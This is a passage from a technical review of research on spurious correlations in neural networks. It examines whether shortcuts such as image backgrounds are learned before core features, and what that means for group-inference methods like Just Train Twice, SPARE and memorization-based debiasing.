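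The table gives worst-group accuracy. UrbanCars contains pictures of cars with two shortcuts, the background and a second object such as a fireplug or a cow. Each shortcut matches the label 95 per cent of the time.

| Dataset | Standard training | Just Train Twice | SPARE | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 83.1% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| Coloured digits | 0.0% | 74.5% | 83.0% | 78.5% |
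| UrbanCars | 28.4% | 55.8% | 76.9% | 75.2% |

SPARE beats Group DRO on all four datasets without group labels for the training data, although Yang and colleagues used labelled validation data to choose the clustering epoch.

Clustering within each class also avoids a weakness of error sets, which often contain mostly the rarer class. On CelebA, the groups that Just Train Twice inferred mainly followed hair colour, while SPARE's mainly followed gender. But for CelebA, Yang and colleagues clustered the features in the layer before the output, which the theorem doesn't cover.

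SPARE's better groups explain only part of its improvement over Just Train Twice. When Yang and colleagues combined SPARE's groups with Just Train Twice's upweighting on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 86.2 per cent. That is 3.1 points above Just Train Twice with its own groups and 5.4 points below SPARE with its own sampling rule. The Just Train Twice figures have standard deviations of about 3.5 points, so the groups' share of the improvement is approximate.

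Yang and colleagues also tested SPARE on Restricted ImageNet, a set of ordinary photographs in nine classes with no known shortcut. They trained a network from scratch and looked at the clusters at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. By epoch 8, one cluster of insects consisted largely of insects on green leaves, and the network was misclassifying many frogs as insects. They then labelled the backgrounds by hand to measure the effect. SPARE raised accuracy on minority frogs from 80.8 to 92.3 per cent, and on minority insects from 91.7 to 92.9. I find this gain less impressive than the discovery of the shortcut, because the frog accuracies reported for all the methods are multiples of 1/26, so the group may have only 26 test images, in which case the gain is three frogs.

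### Strength times correlation

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (June 2026) gives a simpler condition in a theorem about infinitely wide networks. In such a network, a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel describes how much training on one example changes the output for another. The proof assumes that the network processes the core feature and the shortcut in separate parts that share no parameters.

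Let $y$ be the label and $a$ the value of the shortcut, each +1 or −1, and let $\alpha$ be the correlation strength. Training on one example moves the core part's output for another by an amount proportional to $\beta^c$, in the same direction if their labels match and in the opposite direction if not. The shortcut part works the same way, except that the amount is proportional to $\beta^s$ and the direction depends on whether the shortcut values match. The main text treats $\beta^c$ and $\beta^s$ as unknown non-negative numbers, and the appendix defines them as these kernel coefficients.

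At the start, every example pushes equally hard towards its own label. For the core feature all the pushes agree, so its part of the output grows at a rate of $\beta^c/2$. For the shortcut, a share $\alpha$ of the examples push one way and $1-\alpha$ push the other, which leaves $\beta^s(2\alpha-1)/2$. The output for a minority example therefore moves towards the correct label at a rate of

$$\frac{\beta^c}{2}-\frac{\beta^s(2\alpha-1)}{2}.$$

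For a majority example the two terms add instead. The shortcut is learned faster, and minority examples start moving towards the wrong label, exactly when

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c.$$

At a correlation strength of 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the shortcut must be more than 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as strong as the core feature to be learned first. At 0.75, it must be more than twice as strong. On CelebA, where the correlation strength is only about 0.55, gender would have to be about ten times as strong as hair colour. That high threshold is probably mostly a sign that CelebA fits the model poorly.

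With balanced classes, Yang and colleagues' formula for the first steps gives the same condition, with squared length as the measure of strength. Both analyses treat early learning as nearly linear, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The choice of measure changes the threshold. The June paper's check on synthetic data uses a feature's length in the condition, but the kernel coefficient for the linear model in that check is the length squared. A threshold of 1.11 in strength therefore corresponds to only about 1.05 in length.

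Minority examples can lag behind even when the condition fails. If the correlation strength is 0.95 and the shortcut is half as strong as the core feature, the output for minority examples moves in the right direction from the start, but at 38 per cent of the majority's speed. Ranking examples by loss might still reveal them, but the list of errors would do so only by accident.

The appendix extends the result to feature strengths that vary between examples and to multiple shortcuts. When strengths vary, the loss on a minority example with a clear core feature and a faint shortcut can fall from the start. This may be one reason why the error set in Just Train Twice missed most landbirds on water. When there are several shortcuts, their effects add up. Suppose an UrbanCars picture has a misleading background but a helpful second object, and the two shortcuts are equally strong. Their effects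 cancel, so the core feature makes the picture's loss fall from the start. Early errors would then mainly identify pictures in which both shortcuts mislead.

The theorem guarantees that, for some period after training starts, minority losses stay above the loss of a 50/50 guess and majority losses stay below it. It doesn't give the length of that period, so it gives no way to choose which epoch to use.

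The paper's method chooses a small training set. It trains a biased network for a tenth of the usual number of epochs, giving more weight to examples with low loss, and then trains a second network to learn what the first one missed. It fills the training set first with examples that were hard for the biased network. On Waterbirds, an ordinary network trained on the selected 10 per cent reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9 per cent, compared with 81.2 per cent for class-balanced training on the full dataset and 92.7 per cent for a selection made with the true group labels. A tenth of Waterbirds is about 480 images, so a selection that found all 240 minority examples would be half minority.

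### A core feature that no linear model can learn

LaBonte and Muthukumar avoid the linear approximation. Their inputs are strings of $d$ entries, each plus or minus one. The label depends on the core feature, which is whether the first two entries differ. This rule is known as exclusive or (XOR), and neither entry predicts the label alone. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a minority share $\lambda$ of the examples. A linear model can use the shortcut but can't learn the core feature.

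A network with one hidden layer provably comes to rely entirely on the shortcut if $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the inputs get longer. Accuracy approaches 100 per cent on the majority and zero on the minority, even with enough training data to learn XOR without the shortcut. The weights on both features grow by a roughly constant factor per step, but the shortcut gets a much larger initial boost. Once the network classifies the majority examples with high confidence, they produce hardly any gradient, and learning of the core feature nearly stops.

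The full theorem doesn't apply to real datasets, where the minority share is fixed, but the proof for the early phase still does. In simulations with a large enough fixed share, several neurons learned XOR around step 500 while others kept the shortcut, and minority accuracy eventually became high.

An idealised calculation for a single neuron suggests how long the shortcut stays in front. The core feature then grows at a rate of

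$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

which is 0.28 for a minority share of 5 per cent and 0.09 for 1 per cent. With the rarer minority, the shortcut would dominate for about three times as long, so the timing of group inference would matter less. But there would be only a fifth as many minority examples to find.

This proof covers one pair of features that differ greatly in complexity. Qiu, Kuang and Goel vary that difference in experiments with other Boolean functions.

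### Reading difficulty from depth

None of these theorems gives a practitioner a way to measure difficulty in a trained network. Murali and colleagues propose one, based on three premises:

1. Shortcuts hurt generalisation only when they are easier to learn than the core features.
2. The early layers of a network tend to learn easy features, and the later layers hard ones.
3. Networks learn easy features much earlier in training than hard ones.

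If all three hold, easy features that appear in the early layers soon after training starts may be harmful shortcuts. Murali and colleagues look for them by tracking prediction depth, the layer at which the prediction for an example settles, during training. At each layer, a simple classifier predicts the example's label from the 29 training examples with the most similar representations. They leave the depth undefined while the predictions in the last few layers are still split almost evenly between classes.

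The diagnosis uses a histogram of these depths. A large peak in the early layers is suspicious when the task should be hard, and heat maps can then suggest what those layers respond to. When Murali and colleagues added a white patch to Japanese characters, with a different position for each class, the mean depth fell from 5.25 to 1.06. The network trained on these images scored about 8 per cent on characters without the patch, compared with about 98 per cent for a network trained on the originals.

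In the 121-layer collapsed-lung detector, the suspicious peaks in the first epoch were at layers 4 and 40 and barely changed afterwards. A third peak, at layer 88, grew as the network learned harder examples. This fits the premise that networks learn easy features early.

A more controlled comparison used photographs of cows and birds. When 90 per cent of the training images showed cows on grass or birds on water, the histogram of depths peaked at the first layer, and accuracy on test images with swapped backgrounds was 59.9 per cent. With balanced training data, the depths moved towards later layers and accuracy rose to 80.2 per cent.

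A low depth shows that an example is easy for the network, not that the network is using a shortcut. Ordinary handwritten digits have a low depth too. Murali and colleagues find early peaks in chest X-rays suspicious because radiologists consider the diagnosis difficult, and that knowledge comes from outside the dataset. The method also works poorly when the core feature and the shortcut are similarly difficult. In their stacked images with the smallest difference in depth, the random initialization determined which one the network used.

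### Checking the conditions

The theorems hold only under conditions that can't be checked in an unannotated dataset. Calculating $\alpha$ requires knowing the shortcut's value for each example, which is the annotation that group inference is supposed to replace. Comparing $\beta^s$ with $\beta^c$, or the two noise-to-signal ratios, requires separating the features. The June paper could show that a network's response to backgrounds settled before its response to birds because Waterbirds was made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. Doing the same for a chest X-ray would require first deciding which parts of it are the shortcut.

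A clear separation in the outputs also does not prove that the condition was met. In Yang and colleagues' model, only the shortcut can produce clusters within a class, because all members of the class share one core vector. Real waterbirds belong to many species, and a network may learn to recognise some species sooner than others. The clusters could then correspond to species instead of background, and upweighting the smaller cluster would leave the shortcut in place.

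On Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues identified the shortcut by looking at the images. They saw that the cluster was associated with green leaves, and they knew that leaves don't determine whether something is an insect.

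## The case that separate learning phases are a property of the benchmarks

Qiu, Kuang and Goel accept that a network can learn a shortcut before the core feature. But they argue that there is a distinct early phase, in which the network has learned little besides the shortcut, only when the shortcut is far simpler than the core feature, and that researchers have mostly tested group inference on datasets where this is true. To study other cases, they built a dataset in which they could choose the complexity of both features.

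### Features of chosen complexity

Each input is a string of $n$ entries, all plus or minus one. The core feature is a rule $f_c$ applied to $c$ of the entries, the shortcut is a rule $f_s$ applied to $s$ others, and the rest are noise. The label is always the value of $f_c$. With probability $\lambda$, an example comes from the strings on which the two rules agree, and otherwise from those on which they disagree. Here $\lambda$ is the correlation strength, whereas LaBonte and Muthukumar use the letter for the minority share. At $\lambda=0.5$, the shortcut carries no information about the label.

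The rules come from two families. A parity function of degree $d$ multiplies its entries:

$$\chi_d(x)=x_1x_2\cdots x_d.$$

For the string (−1, +1, −1, −1), the product of the entries is −1. Flipping the sign of any entry flips the sign of the product, so someone who knows only three of the four entries can only guess the product. The XOR rule in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof is a parity of degree two with the sign reversed.

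A staircase function adds up the partial products and takes the sign:

$$\mathrm{sc}_d(x)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } x_1+x_1x_2+\dots+x_1x_2\cdots x_d\ge 0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For (+1, −1, −1) the partial products are +1, −1 and +1, which add up to 1, so the answer is +1. In a degree-three staircase, the first entry alone matches the answer on three quarters of all strings, so a network can start there and add one product at a time. Qiu and colleagues think staircases are closer to real data than parity is, because their loss curves look more like those on real data and because real features also build on simpler ones. That is reasonable, but similar curves don't show that real core features have such easy first steps.

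Most of their experiments trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on a stream of fresh examples, so it had no repeated examples to memorize. They measured core correlation, the average product of the network's prediction and the core feature on data with equal groups. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for random guessing, and 0.95 corresponds to 97.5 per cent accuracy.

### The first gradient

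The gradient at the start of training shows which entries the network will learn first. Suppose the two features are parity functions and a neuron's weights are all 1, so that it is active when most entries are positive. The gradient on the weight for entry $x_j$ is proportional to the average of $y\,x_j$ over all examples, with those that don't activate the neuron counted as zero. If $x_j$ is a core entry, $y\,x_j$ is the product of the other $c-1$ core entries. The gradient therefore depends on the correlation $\xi_{c-1}$ between the majority sign of the whole string and a product of $c-1$ entries. The size of this correlation shrinks roughly as $n^{-(c-1)/2}$, because the product of many entries is only weakly related to which sign is more common.

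The same reasoning applies to a shortcut entry, except that the shortcut agrees with the label in a share $\lambda$ of the examples and disagrees in the rest, which brings in a factor of $2\lambda-1$. Leaving out a smaller correction for the noise entries, the two gradients are

$$\text{core: }\tfrac12|\xi_{c-1}|\propto n^{-(c-1)/2},\qquad \text{shortcut: }\tfrac{2\lambda-1}{2}|\xi_{s-1}|\propto(2\lambda-1)\,n^{-(s-1)/2}.$$

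Up to constants, the shortcut leads only if

$$2\lambda-1>n^{-(c-s)/2}.$$

If the degrees are equal, the right-hand side is 1, and the core feature has the larger gradient unless the correlation is complete. If the shortcut is simpler, the threshold drops by a factor of about $\sqrt n$ for each degree of difference.

The defenders' theory leads to much the same conclusion. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* proves a theorem with an inequality of the same form, but with the ratio of the two feature strengths in place of $n^{(c-s)/2}$. LaBonte and Muthukumar compare a shortcut of degree one with a core feature of degree two, and in their proof the core feature's initial boost is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the length of the string. Their proof also covers ordinary training to the end, whereas Qiu and colleagues have to train the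 layers one at a time to prove that the network learns the shortcut.

The constants matter a good deal for short strings. Qiu and colleagues used strings of 20 entries in their parity experiments. With exact values of $\xi$ for 21 entries (the formula needs an odd number), a shortcut of degree 4 starts out ahead of a core feature of degree 10 once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.52. A shortcut of degree 8 does so only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.82, although the rough formula puts that threshold at 0.52. So a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature can start out behind even when its correlation with the label is fairly strong.

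### How a learned shortcut slows the core feature

Suppose the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible and nothing else. Its best policy is to give probability $\lambda$ to the label that the shortcut indicates. Majority examples are a share $\lambda$ of the data, and the network's error on each of them is $1-\lambda$. Minority examples are a share $1-\lambda$, with an error of $\lambda$. Both groups therefore contribute $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ to the gradient on the core feature, for a total of $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$. With no correlation in the data, the total would be $\tfrac12$. The learned shortcut thus multiplies the speed of core learning by

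$$4\lambda(1-\lambda),$$

which is 0.36 at a correlation strength of 0.9, 0.19 at 0.95 and 0.04 at 0.99. At 0.99 the rarest 1 per cent of the data supplies half of what remains.

The experiments broadly agree with this. Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays, probably because the network reached the slow regime sooner. The time needed to learn the core feature changed little until $\lambda$ reached about 0.8, then rose steeply. Given unlimited fresh examples, the network still learned the core feature perfectly at $\lambda=0.99$, so in that setting the shortcut only delayed learning. When the dataset was limited, slower learning also led to a worse final classifier.

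Shortcuts almost as complex as the core feature also slowed the learning of that feature. This is a problem for defenders of the assumption, who divide shortcuts into easy ones that do harm and hard ones that are harmless. A shortcut slightly simpler than the core feature can do harm while the network is learning both, and then there may be no epoch at which the network's errors identify the minority group. The result is consistent with the claim that only easier shortcuts do harm, but it undermines the inference that easier shortcuts are learned in a separate phase.

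### When both features rise together

With parity functions of degree 4 (shortcut) and 10 (core) and $\lambda=0.9$, the network learned in two clear phases. Its correlation with the shortcut rose sharply early in training, and the core feature appeared only later. With staircase functions of degree 7 and 14, the network learned parts of both features at the same time.

The reason follows from the paper's lemmas. In a staircase, every partial product has the same correlation with the full rule, about 0.25 at degree 10 and 0.21 at degree 14. If the degree-10 rule is the shortcut and $\lambda$ is 0.9, its correlations with the label are multiplied by 0.8. The first shortcut entry then has a correlation of about 0.20 with the label, and the first core entry about 0.21. So the shortcut, though simpler as a whole, has no advantage at the start of training.

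Learning part of a parity function doesn't improve a network's predictions, so a small difference in degree can be enough to separate the phases. LaBonte and Muthukumar's two features differ by a single degree, and the network still learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. A bird classifier, by contrast, can presumably classify some birds correctly by colour or size before it learns anything more specific about waterbirds. Whether there is a shortcut-only phase therefore seems to depend on how much learning part of the core feature improves predictions, as well as on the difference in complexity.

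LaBonte and Muthukumar say their results support the finding that the phases can overlap. They point to the opening stage of their proof and to simulations with a fixed minority share. The opening stage is weak support because it is just a very short period when the network's weights on the shortcut settle on the right sign. The simulations are more relevant because real datasets also have a fixed minority share.

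### Shortcut neurons and core neurons

Different neurons in the Boolean networks learn the two features. Some develop large weights on the shortcut entries early and keep them, while others start with little weight on the shortcut entries and slowly gain weight on the core entries. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same division in their simulations.

A network also keeps a strongly correlated shortcut after it has learned the core feature. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a simplified network whose output is the sum of a core part, with confidence $\gamma_c$, and a shortcut part, with confidence $\gamma_s$. Its loss is

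$$\lambda\log\big(1+e^{-\gamma_c-\gamma_s}\big)+(1-\lambda)\log\big(1+e^{\gamma_s-\gamma_c}\big).$$

When the network has not learned the core feature, the best value of $\gamma_s$ is $\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$, or 2.2 at $\lambda=0.9$. They write that it would fall to zero if the network became infinitely confident in the core feature. But the value that minimises this loss for a fixed $\gamma_c$ approaches $\tfrac12\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$ as $\gamma_c$ grows, or 1.1 at the same $\lambda$, so the shortcut should persist more strongly than they suggest. In their experiments, the shortcut did fade when $\lambda$ was only about 0.6.

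This division explains why retraining only the last layer can help. In the parity network, the average last-layer weight on core neurons was 1.58 times that on shortcut neurons, and retraining on data with groups of equal size raised the ratio to 57. In the staircase network, the ratio rose from 1.79 to 17. This repair requires examples from every group, but not an early shortcut phase.

The evidence from image networks is weaker. Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 once to predict the core feature and once to predict the shortcut, then counted the neurons with large weights each time. On Waterbirds they found 135 core neurons and 72 shortcut neurons, with 6 in common. On CelebA the numbers were 149, 134 and 12. But the layer has 2,048 neurons, so two random selections of these sizes would share about 5 neurons on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA. The small overlaps show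 that the retrained classifiers use few neurons, but they are weak evidence about whether training separates the two features.

### Where group inference failed

Qiu and colleagues then tested group inference on two datasets with harder shortcuts. Hard Staircase has 60,000 strings, with a shortcut of degree 10, a core feature of degree 14 and $\lambda=0.9$. Hard Domino stacks pairs of small photographs, as in Murali and colleagues' experiment. The core feature is whether one photograph shows a cat or a dog, the shortcut is whether the other shows a truck or a car, and $\lambda$ is 0.95.

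They paused the first model after every epoch, inferred the minority with Just Train Twice and with SPARE, and compared the result with the true minority using the Jaccard score. For an inferred set $A$ and a true set $B$, this is

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. On both hard datasets it stayed below 0.5 at every epoch. Qiu and colleagues took the best inferred group from any epoch, upsampled it and trained a second model. Worst-group accuracy was 0.42 on Hard Staircase and 0.53 on Hard Domino, where guessing would give 0.5.

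They also report the final core correlation for several methods. Two of these rank the training examples, one by loss and the other by how much two models disagree about them, instead of taking the error set.

| Training | Hard Staircase | Hard Domino |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation in the data | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Standard training | 0.56 | 0.375 |
| Upweight highest loss | −0.31 | −0.22 |
| Upweight highest disagreement | 0.28 | 0 |
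| Just Train Twice | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| SPARE | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Last layer retrained on equal groups | 0.62 | 0.55 |

All four group-inference methods did worse than standard training. The negative values mean that the second model was wrong more often than right. The last row shows that the first model had already learned much of the core feature. A likely reason for the negative values is that the first model's highest-loss examples included many on which the part it had learned indicated the wrong class. Upweighting those examples would teach the second model to predict the opposite of what that part indicates, even though it is useful evidence.

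The accuracies are better evidence of failure than the Jaccard scores, because the second model can still improve worst-group accuracy when the error set matches the true minority poorly. By Liu and colleagues' counts for Waterbirds, their error set contains about 118 of the 240 minority examples and 139 others, for a Jaccard score of only 0.31, yet Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy considerably.

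The labels in Hard Staircase may also be unbalanced. The definition counts a sum of zero as +1, and sums of zero are common when the degree is even. The rules of degree 10 and 14 would then give +1 on about 62 and 60 per cent of all possible strings, although the paper assumes an even split. If the data followed the definition, some of the first model's errors may be due to the rarer label instead of the shortcut. The methods also failed on Hard Domino, which does not have this problem.

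### Are the usual benchmarks the exception?

A defender can reply that Qiu and colleagues built these datasets to be hard. Their training curves show an early rise in the shortcut on Waterbirds, coloured digits and the simpler domino images, at least when the network isn't pretrained. On data of this kind, group inference identified the minority fairly well. The theorem behind SPARE guarantees a separation only when the shortcut's effect on the output is large compared with the noise.

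Recent work still builds on the same premise. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) states that a model becomes biased only when the spurious features are stronger. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) studies what it calls one of the most canonical cases, in which the core feature predicts the label perfectly but is harder to learn. If researchers choose tasks because the shortcut is easier to learn, success on those tasks can't show how often real shortcuts are easier to learn.

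The natural test is data that nobody built around a shortcut. Qiu and colleagues report that group inference matched the true minority poorly on all the real datasets they tried, but they doubt that MultiNLI and CivilComments are suitable tests. In text, the shortcut and the core feature are mixed together. Removing "never" from a sentence removes the shortcut but also changes the sentence's meaning, which may change the correct label. Some labels are ambiguous even to people. These criticisms are fair, but they also apply to the Boolean framework, which assumes that the two features are separate and that the core feature determines the label exactly. The framework shows that overlapping phases can occur, but not that they are common.

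Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, reached a similar verdict on MultiNLI by another route. They compared 22 methods across several benchmarks and found that the benchmarks often disagreed about which methods were best. In the published results they started from, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. To see why, they measured how much of a task's difficulty comes from the shortcut:

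$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{worst-group labels}\mid\text{model trained with group weights})}{P(\text{worst-group labels}\mid\text{standard model})}.$$

A high $K$ means a model does much better on the worst test group when group weights discourage it from using the shortcut. $K$ fell when Bell and colleagues made the Waterbirds backgrounds noisier, which makes the shortcut harder to learn, and rose when they made the birds noisier. These results support the defenders' view that the relative difficulty of the two features matters.

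MultiNLI has a $K$ of −0.15, so the shortcut doesn't seem to make its worst group difficult. MultiNLI also failed the validity test, which checks whether benchmarks with similar values of $K$ rank methods similarly. If the negation shortcut contributes so little to that difficulty, the failure of group inference on MultiNLI is weak evidence against the learned-first assumption.

CivilComments has a $K$ of 1.00 and did better on the validity test, so the two text datasets shouldn't be dismissed together. But weighting examples by the inverse of their group's size also makes toxic comments less rare. The high $K$ may therefore result as much from class imbalance as from the mention of an identity.

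### Easy shortcuts that most examples lack

The benchmarks may be unrepresentative in another way. In Waterbirds every picture has a background that suggests a label, whereas most real examples may contain no misleading feature at all. Kuang and colleagues measure this with two quantities. The magnitude of a feature value $a$ is how far it shifts the distribution of labels, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution overall and the distribution among examples with that value:

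$$\rho_a=\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y),\,P(y\mid a)\big).$$

Prevalence is the share of examples whose feature value exceeds a given threshold in magnitude. At a threshold of 0.1, prevalence is 1 in the constructed benchmarks examined. It is 0.08 for the link between men and skateboards in COCO, a collection of photographs from the internet, and 0.15 for the link between race and risk score in COMPAS, a dataset of predictions about whether offenders will reoffend. Two datasets are too few to show what real data are generally like.

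Kuang and colleagues also prove that prevalence can be high only if the shortcut and the label are about equally common. Waterbirds meets this condition, because 26 per cent of its training pictures have water backgrounds and 23 per cent show waterbirds. CelebA does not, because 58 per cent of its pictures show women and 15 per cent show people with blond hair.

Low shortcut prevalence creates a problem for group inference even when the shortcut is very easy to learn. If most digits have no colour that predicts their label, the first model has to learn their shapes as well, much as it would if the data contained no shortcut. Learning from Failure then gives these digits little weight, although they are the best examples for learning the core feature.

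To test this, Kuang and colleagues kept the features of two familiar datasets and changed only how strong and how common the bias was. The table gives average accuracy on balanced test data. For the last column, they scrambled the images for the first model, as in their test without a shortcut.

| Dataset and bias | Standard training | Learning from Failure | With scrambled images |
|---|---|---|---|
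| Colored MNIST, strong and common | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| Colored MNIST, strong but rare | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| Colored MNIST, weak and rare | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, strong and common | 35.4% | 39.0% | 41.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, strong but rare | 65.1% | 54.1% | 63.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, weak and rare | 64.3% | 55.4% | 62.7% |

Learning from Failure helped only when the bias was both strong and common, as it is in the benchmarks. Colour is no harder to learn when fewer digits carry it, so an overly complex shortcut can't explain why the method failed when the bias was rare. Scrambling removed most of the damage, which supports the idea that the first model was learning the core feature. When the bias was rare, scrambling seldom beat standard training on average, but with a strong bias it raised accuracy on digits whose colour pointed to the wrong label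 from 85.2 to 90.6 per cent.

Just Train Twice had mixed results on the real datasets in the same study. It lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 76.4 to 73.0 per cent, but raised it on CivilComments from 50.9 to 59.5 and on CelebA from 45.6 to 73.1. The two datasets where it helped are the ones with a rare class. Upweighting errors on these datasets also helps to balance the classes, so the gains are poor evidence that the first model had a separate shortcut phase.

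## The case that memorization, not timing, carries the signal

Just Train Twice and SPARE look at a network early in training, because a large network that has finished training makes no errors on its training data. Other researchers look at finished networks. They argue that a network relying on the background gets the exceptions right by memorizing them. A memorized example should behave differently from one that the network classifies by a general rule.

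### Fitting 56 birds one by one

A network that has learned only the background misclassifies all 56 waterbirds on land and all 184 landbirds on water. Once its loss on the majority is nearly zero, these images supply almost all of the remaining gradient. The network could reduce its loss on the 56 waterbirds by learning what waterbirds look like. It could also memorize each image, for example by associating a particular branch in the corner with the waterbird label. Either way the training loss falls to zero, and a network with millions of parameters has more than enough capacity to memorize 56 images.

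Vitaly Feldman, whom the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) credits with the first formal definition of memorization, studied the phenomenon in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). The memorization score of example $i$ in a dataset $D$, for a training procedure $A$, is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,D,i)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus i)}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

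The first probability is for models trained on all the data, and the second is for models trained without example $i$. A score of 1 means models get the example right only if they trained on it, and a score of 0 means training on it makes no difference.

Calculating this exactly would mean retraining many times for every example, but test accuracy gives a rough average for each group, because test images are also images the network has not trained on. Kumar reports test accuracy by group for an ordinary network trained to convergence on Waterbirds. If that network classified every training example correctly, the average score in each group is about 1 minus its test accuracy:

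| Group | Training examples | Test accuracy | Average score | Examples memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.7% | 0.003 | 10 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 77.8% | 0.22 | 41 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 57.3% | 0.43 | 24 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 93.6% | 0.06 | 68 |

Memorization is much more common in the minority groups. But the network also recognises more than half of the new waterbirds on land, so it has learned a good deal about birds. By this estimate, a perfect list of memorized examples would be about 45 per cent minority. That is far better than the 5 per cent in the full dataset, but just over half the list would still be majority examples, mostly waterbirds on water.

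### A linear model that memorizes its exceptions

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple case in which memorization determines whether a shortcut does lasting harm. Each input has three parts: a core feature that matches the label $y=\pm1$, a shortcut $a=\pm1$ multiplied by a strength $\gamma$, and $d$ example-specific random numbers with variance $\sigma^2$. The random numbers represent irrelevant details such as the branch in the corner.

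In the experiment, the shortcut agreed with the label in 90 per cent of the training examples and had a strength of 5. Without the random numbers, the model learned the shortcut first but then shifted to the core feature, because it had no other way to fit the minority. It eventually classified new minority examples correctly. With the random numbers, the model used them to memorize the minority and failed on new minority examples.

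The proof in the Bayat and colleagues preprint shows why. Let $w_c$ and $w_s$ be a linear model's weights on the core feature and the shortcut. For a minority example in the training set, the margin (the output in favour of the correct label) is approximately

$$(w_c-\gamma w_s)+\sigma^2 d\,|\alpha_i|,$$

where $|\alpha_i|$ measures how strongly training on that example shaped the weights. The second term comes from the example's own random details, which hardly overlap with anyone else's when $d$ is large. A new minority example has only the first term. Without random details the second term vanishes, so the model can fit the minority only if $w_c>\gamma w_s$, and then it also gets new minority examples right. With enough of them, the second term can make up for a shortcut that outweighs the core feature. The training accuracy is perfect in both cases.

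Bayat and colleagues prove that in the second case the model eventually predicts the shortcut's value for every new input. The theorem holds in the limit of a large dataset and a vanishing penalty on the weights, for any correlation strength above 0.501. It also requires $\gamma$ to be much larger than $\sigma\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of majority examples. They explain that this condition ensures that gradient descent learns the shortcut faster than the other features, so their theorem about memorization still assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn.

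They conclude that a shortcut does not always ruin a model on its own, but does when combined with memorization. The Boolean networks of Qiu, Kuang and Goel fit this well, since they had no repeated examples to memorize and eventually learned the core feature despite a strong shortcut. Lasting harm can also occur without memorization. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, a lack of gradient is enough to stall learning of the core feature.

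### Looking for memorized examples inside networks

Bayat and colleagues estimated memorization scores on Waterbirds with TRAK, a method that approximates the effect of each training example without retraining. Under standard training, minority groups had higher scores than majority groups.

Nanfack and Belilovsky looked for the neurons responsible. They trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA and took 100 blond men and 100 people from the other groups. For each person, they removed neurons one at a time until the prediction flipped, choosing neurons that mattered for that person but not for a random batch of others. Predictions for blond men flipped after fewer removals. When they removed one blond man's critical neurons and tested the network on new faces, worst-group accuracy rose in about 75 per cent of cases.

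A simpler explanation for the first result is that the network was less confident about blond men. A prediction near the boundary between classes flips easily, whether or not the network memorized the example. The second result is harder to explain that way, since removing neurons that carried a weak but general rule for blond men should have made the network worse at recognising blond men it hadn't seen before.

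FairDropout, the method they built on this, sets aside separate neurons for memorization. In one layer, a fixed share of the neurons is active for every example. Each training example also gets its own random subset of the remaining neurons, which the network can use to store that example's details. At test time, the method switches off these extra neurons. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was about 45 per cent with the extra neurons on and about 80 per cent with them off.

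In a comparison without group labels, FairDropout beat Just Train Twice on all five datasets, by 27 points on CelebA and by 3 to 7 points on the others. The CelebA gain is less impressive because simply resampling the classes scored 74.1 per cent, close to FairDropout's 75.6. On MultiNLI, where class imbalance is not an issue, FairDropout scored 70.3 per cent, compared with 66.4 for standard training and 66.8 for resampling.

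You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trace a ResNet-50's training accuracy on the minority groups in Waterbirds to a handful of neurons. Zeroing out up to three of the neurons with the largest weights or gradients changed training accuracy by as much as 11.96 points in a minority group (22 of the 184 landbirds on water), but by no more than 2.15 points in any majority group.

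If those neurons store individual training images, removing them should affect training accuracy more than test accuracy. For waterbirds on land, zeroing the three neurons with the largest weights changed training accuracy by 10.72 points, or six birds, and test accuracy by only 0.31 points. For landbirds on water, contrary to the memorization account, it changed test accuracy more than training accuracy, by 2.17 points compared with 1.63.

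The network in this study had also fitted only 47.83 per cent of the training images of landbirds on water and 69.64 per cent of those of waterbirds on land. Its test accuracy on these groups was 35.68 and 56.98 per cent, so memorization can account for a gap of 12 or 13 points in each. The network did poorly on the minority mostly because it had not fitted those training examples, and an ordinary error set would have included many of them.

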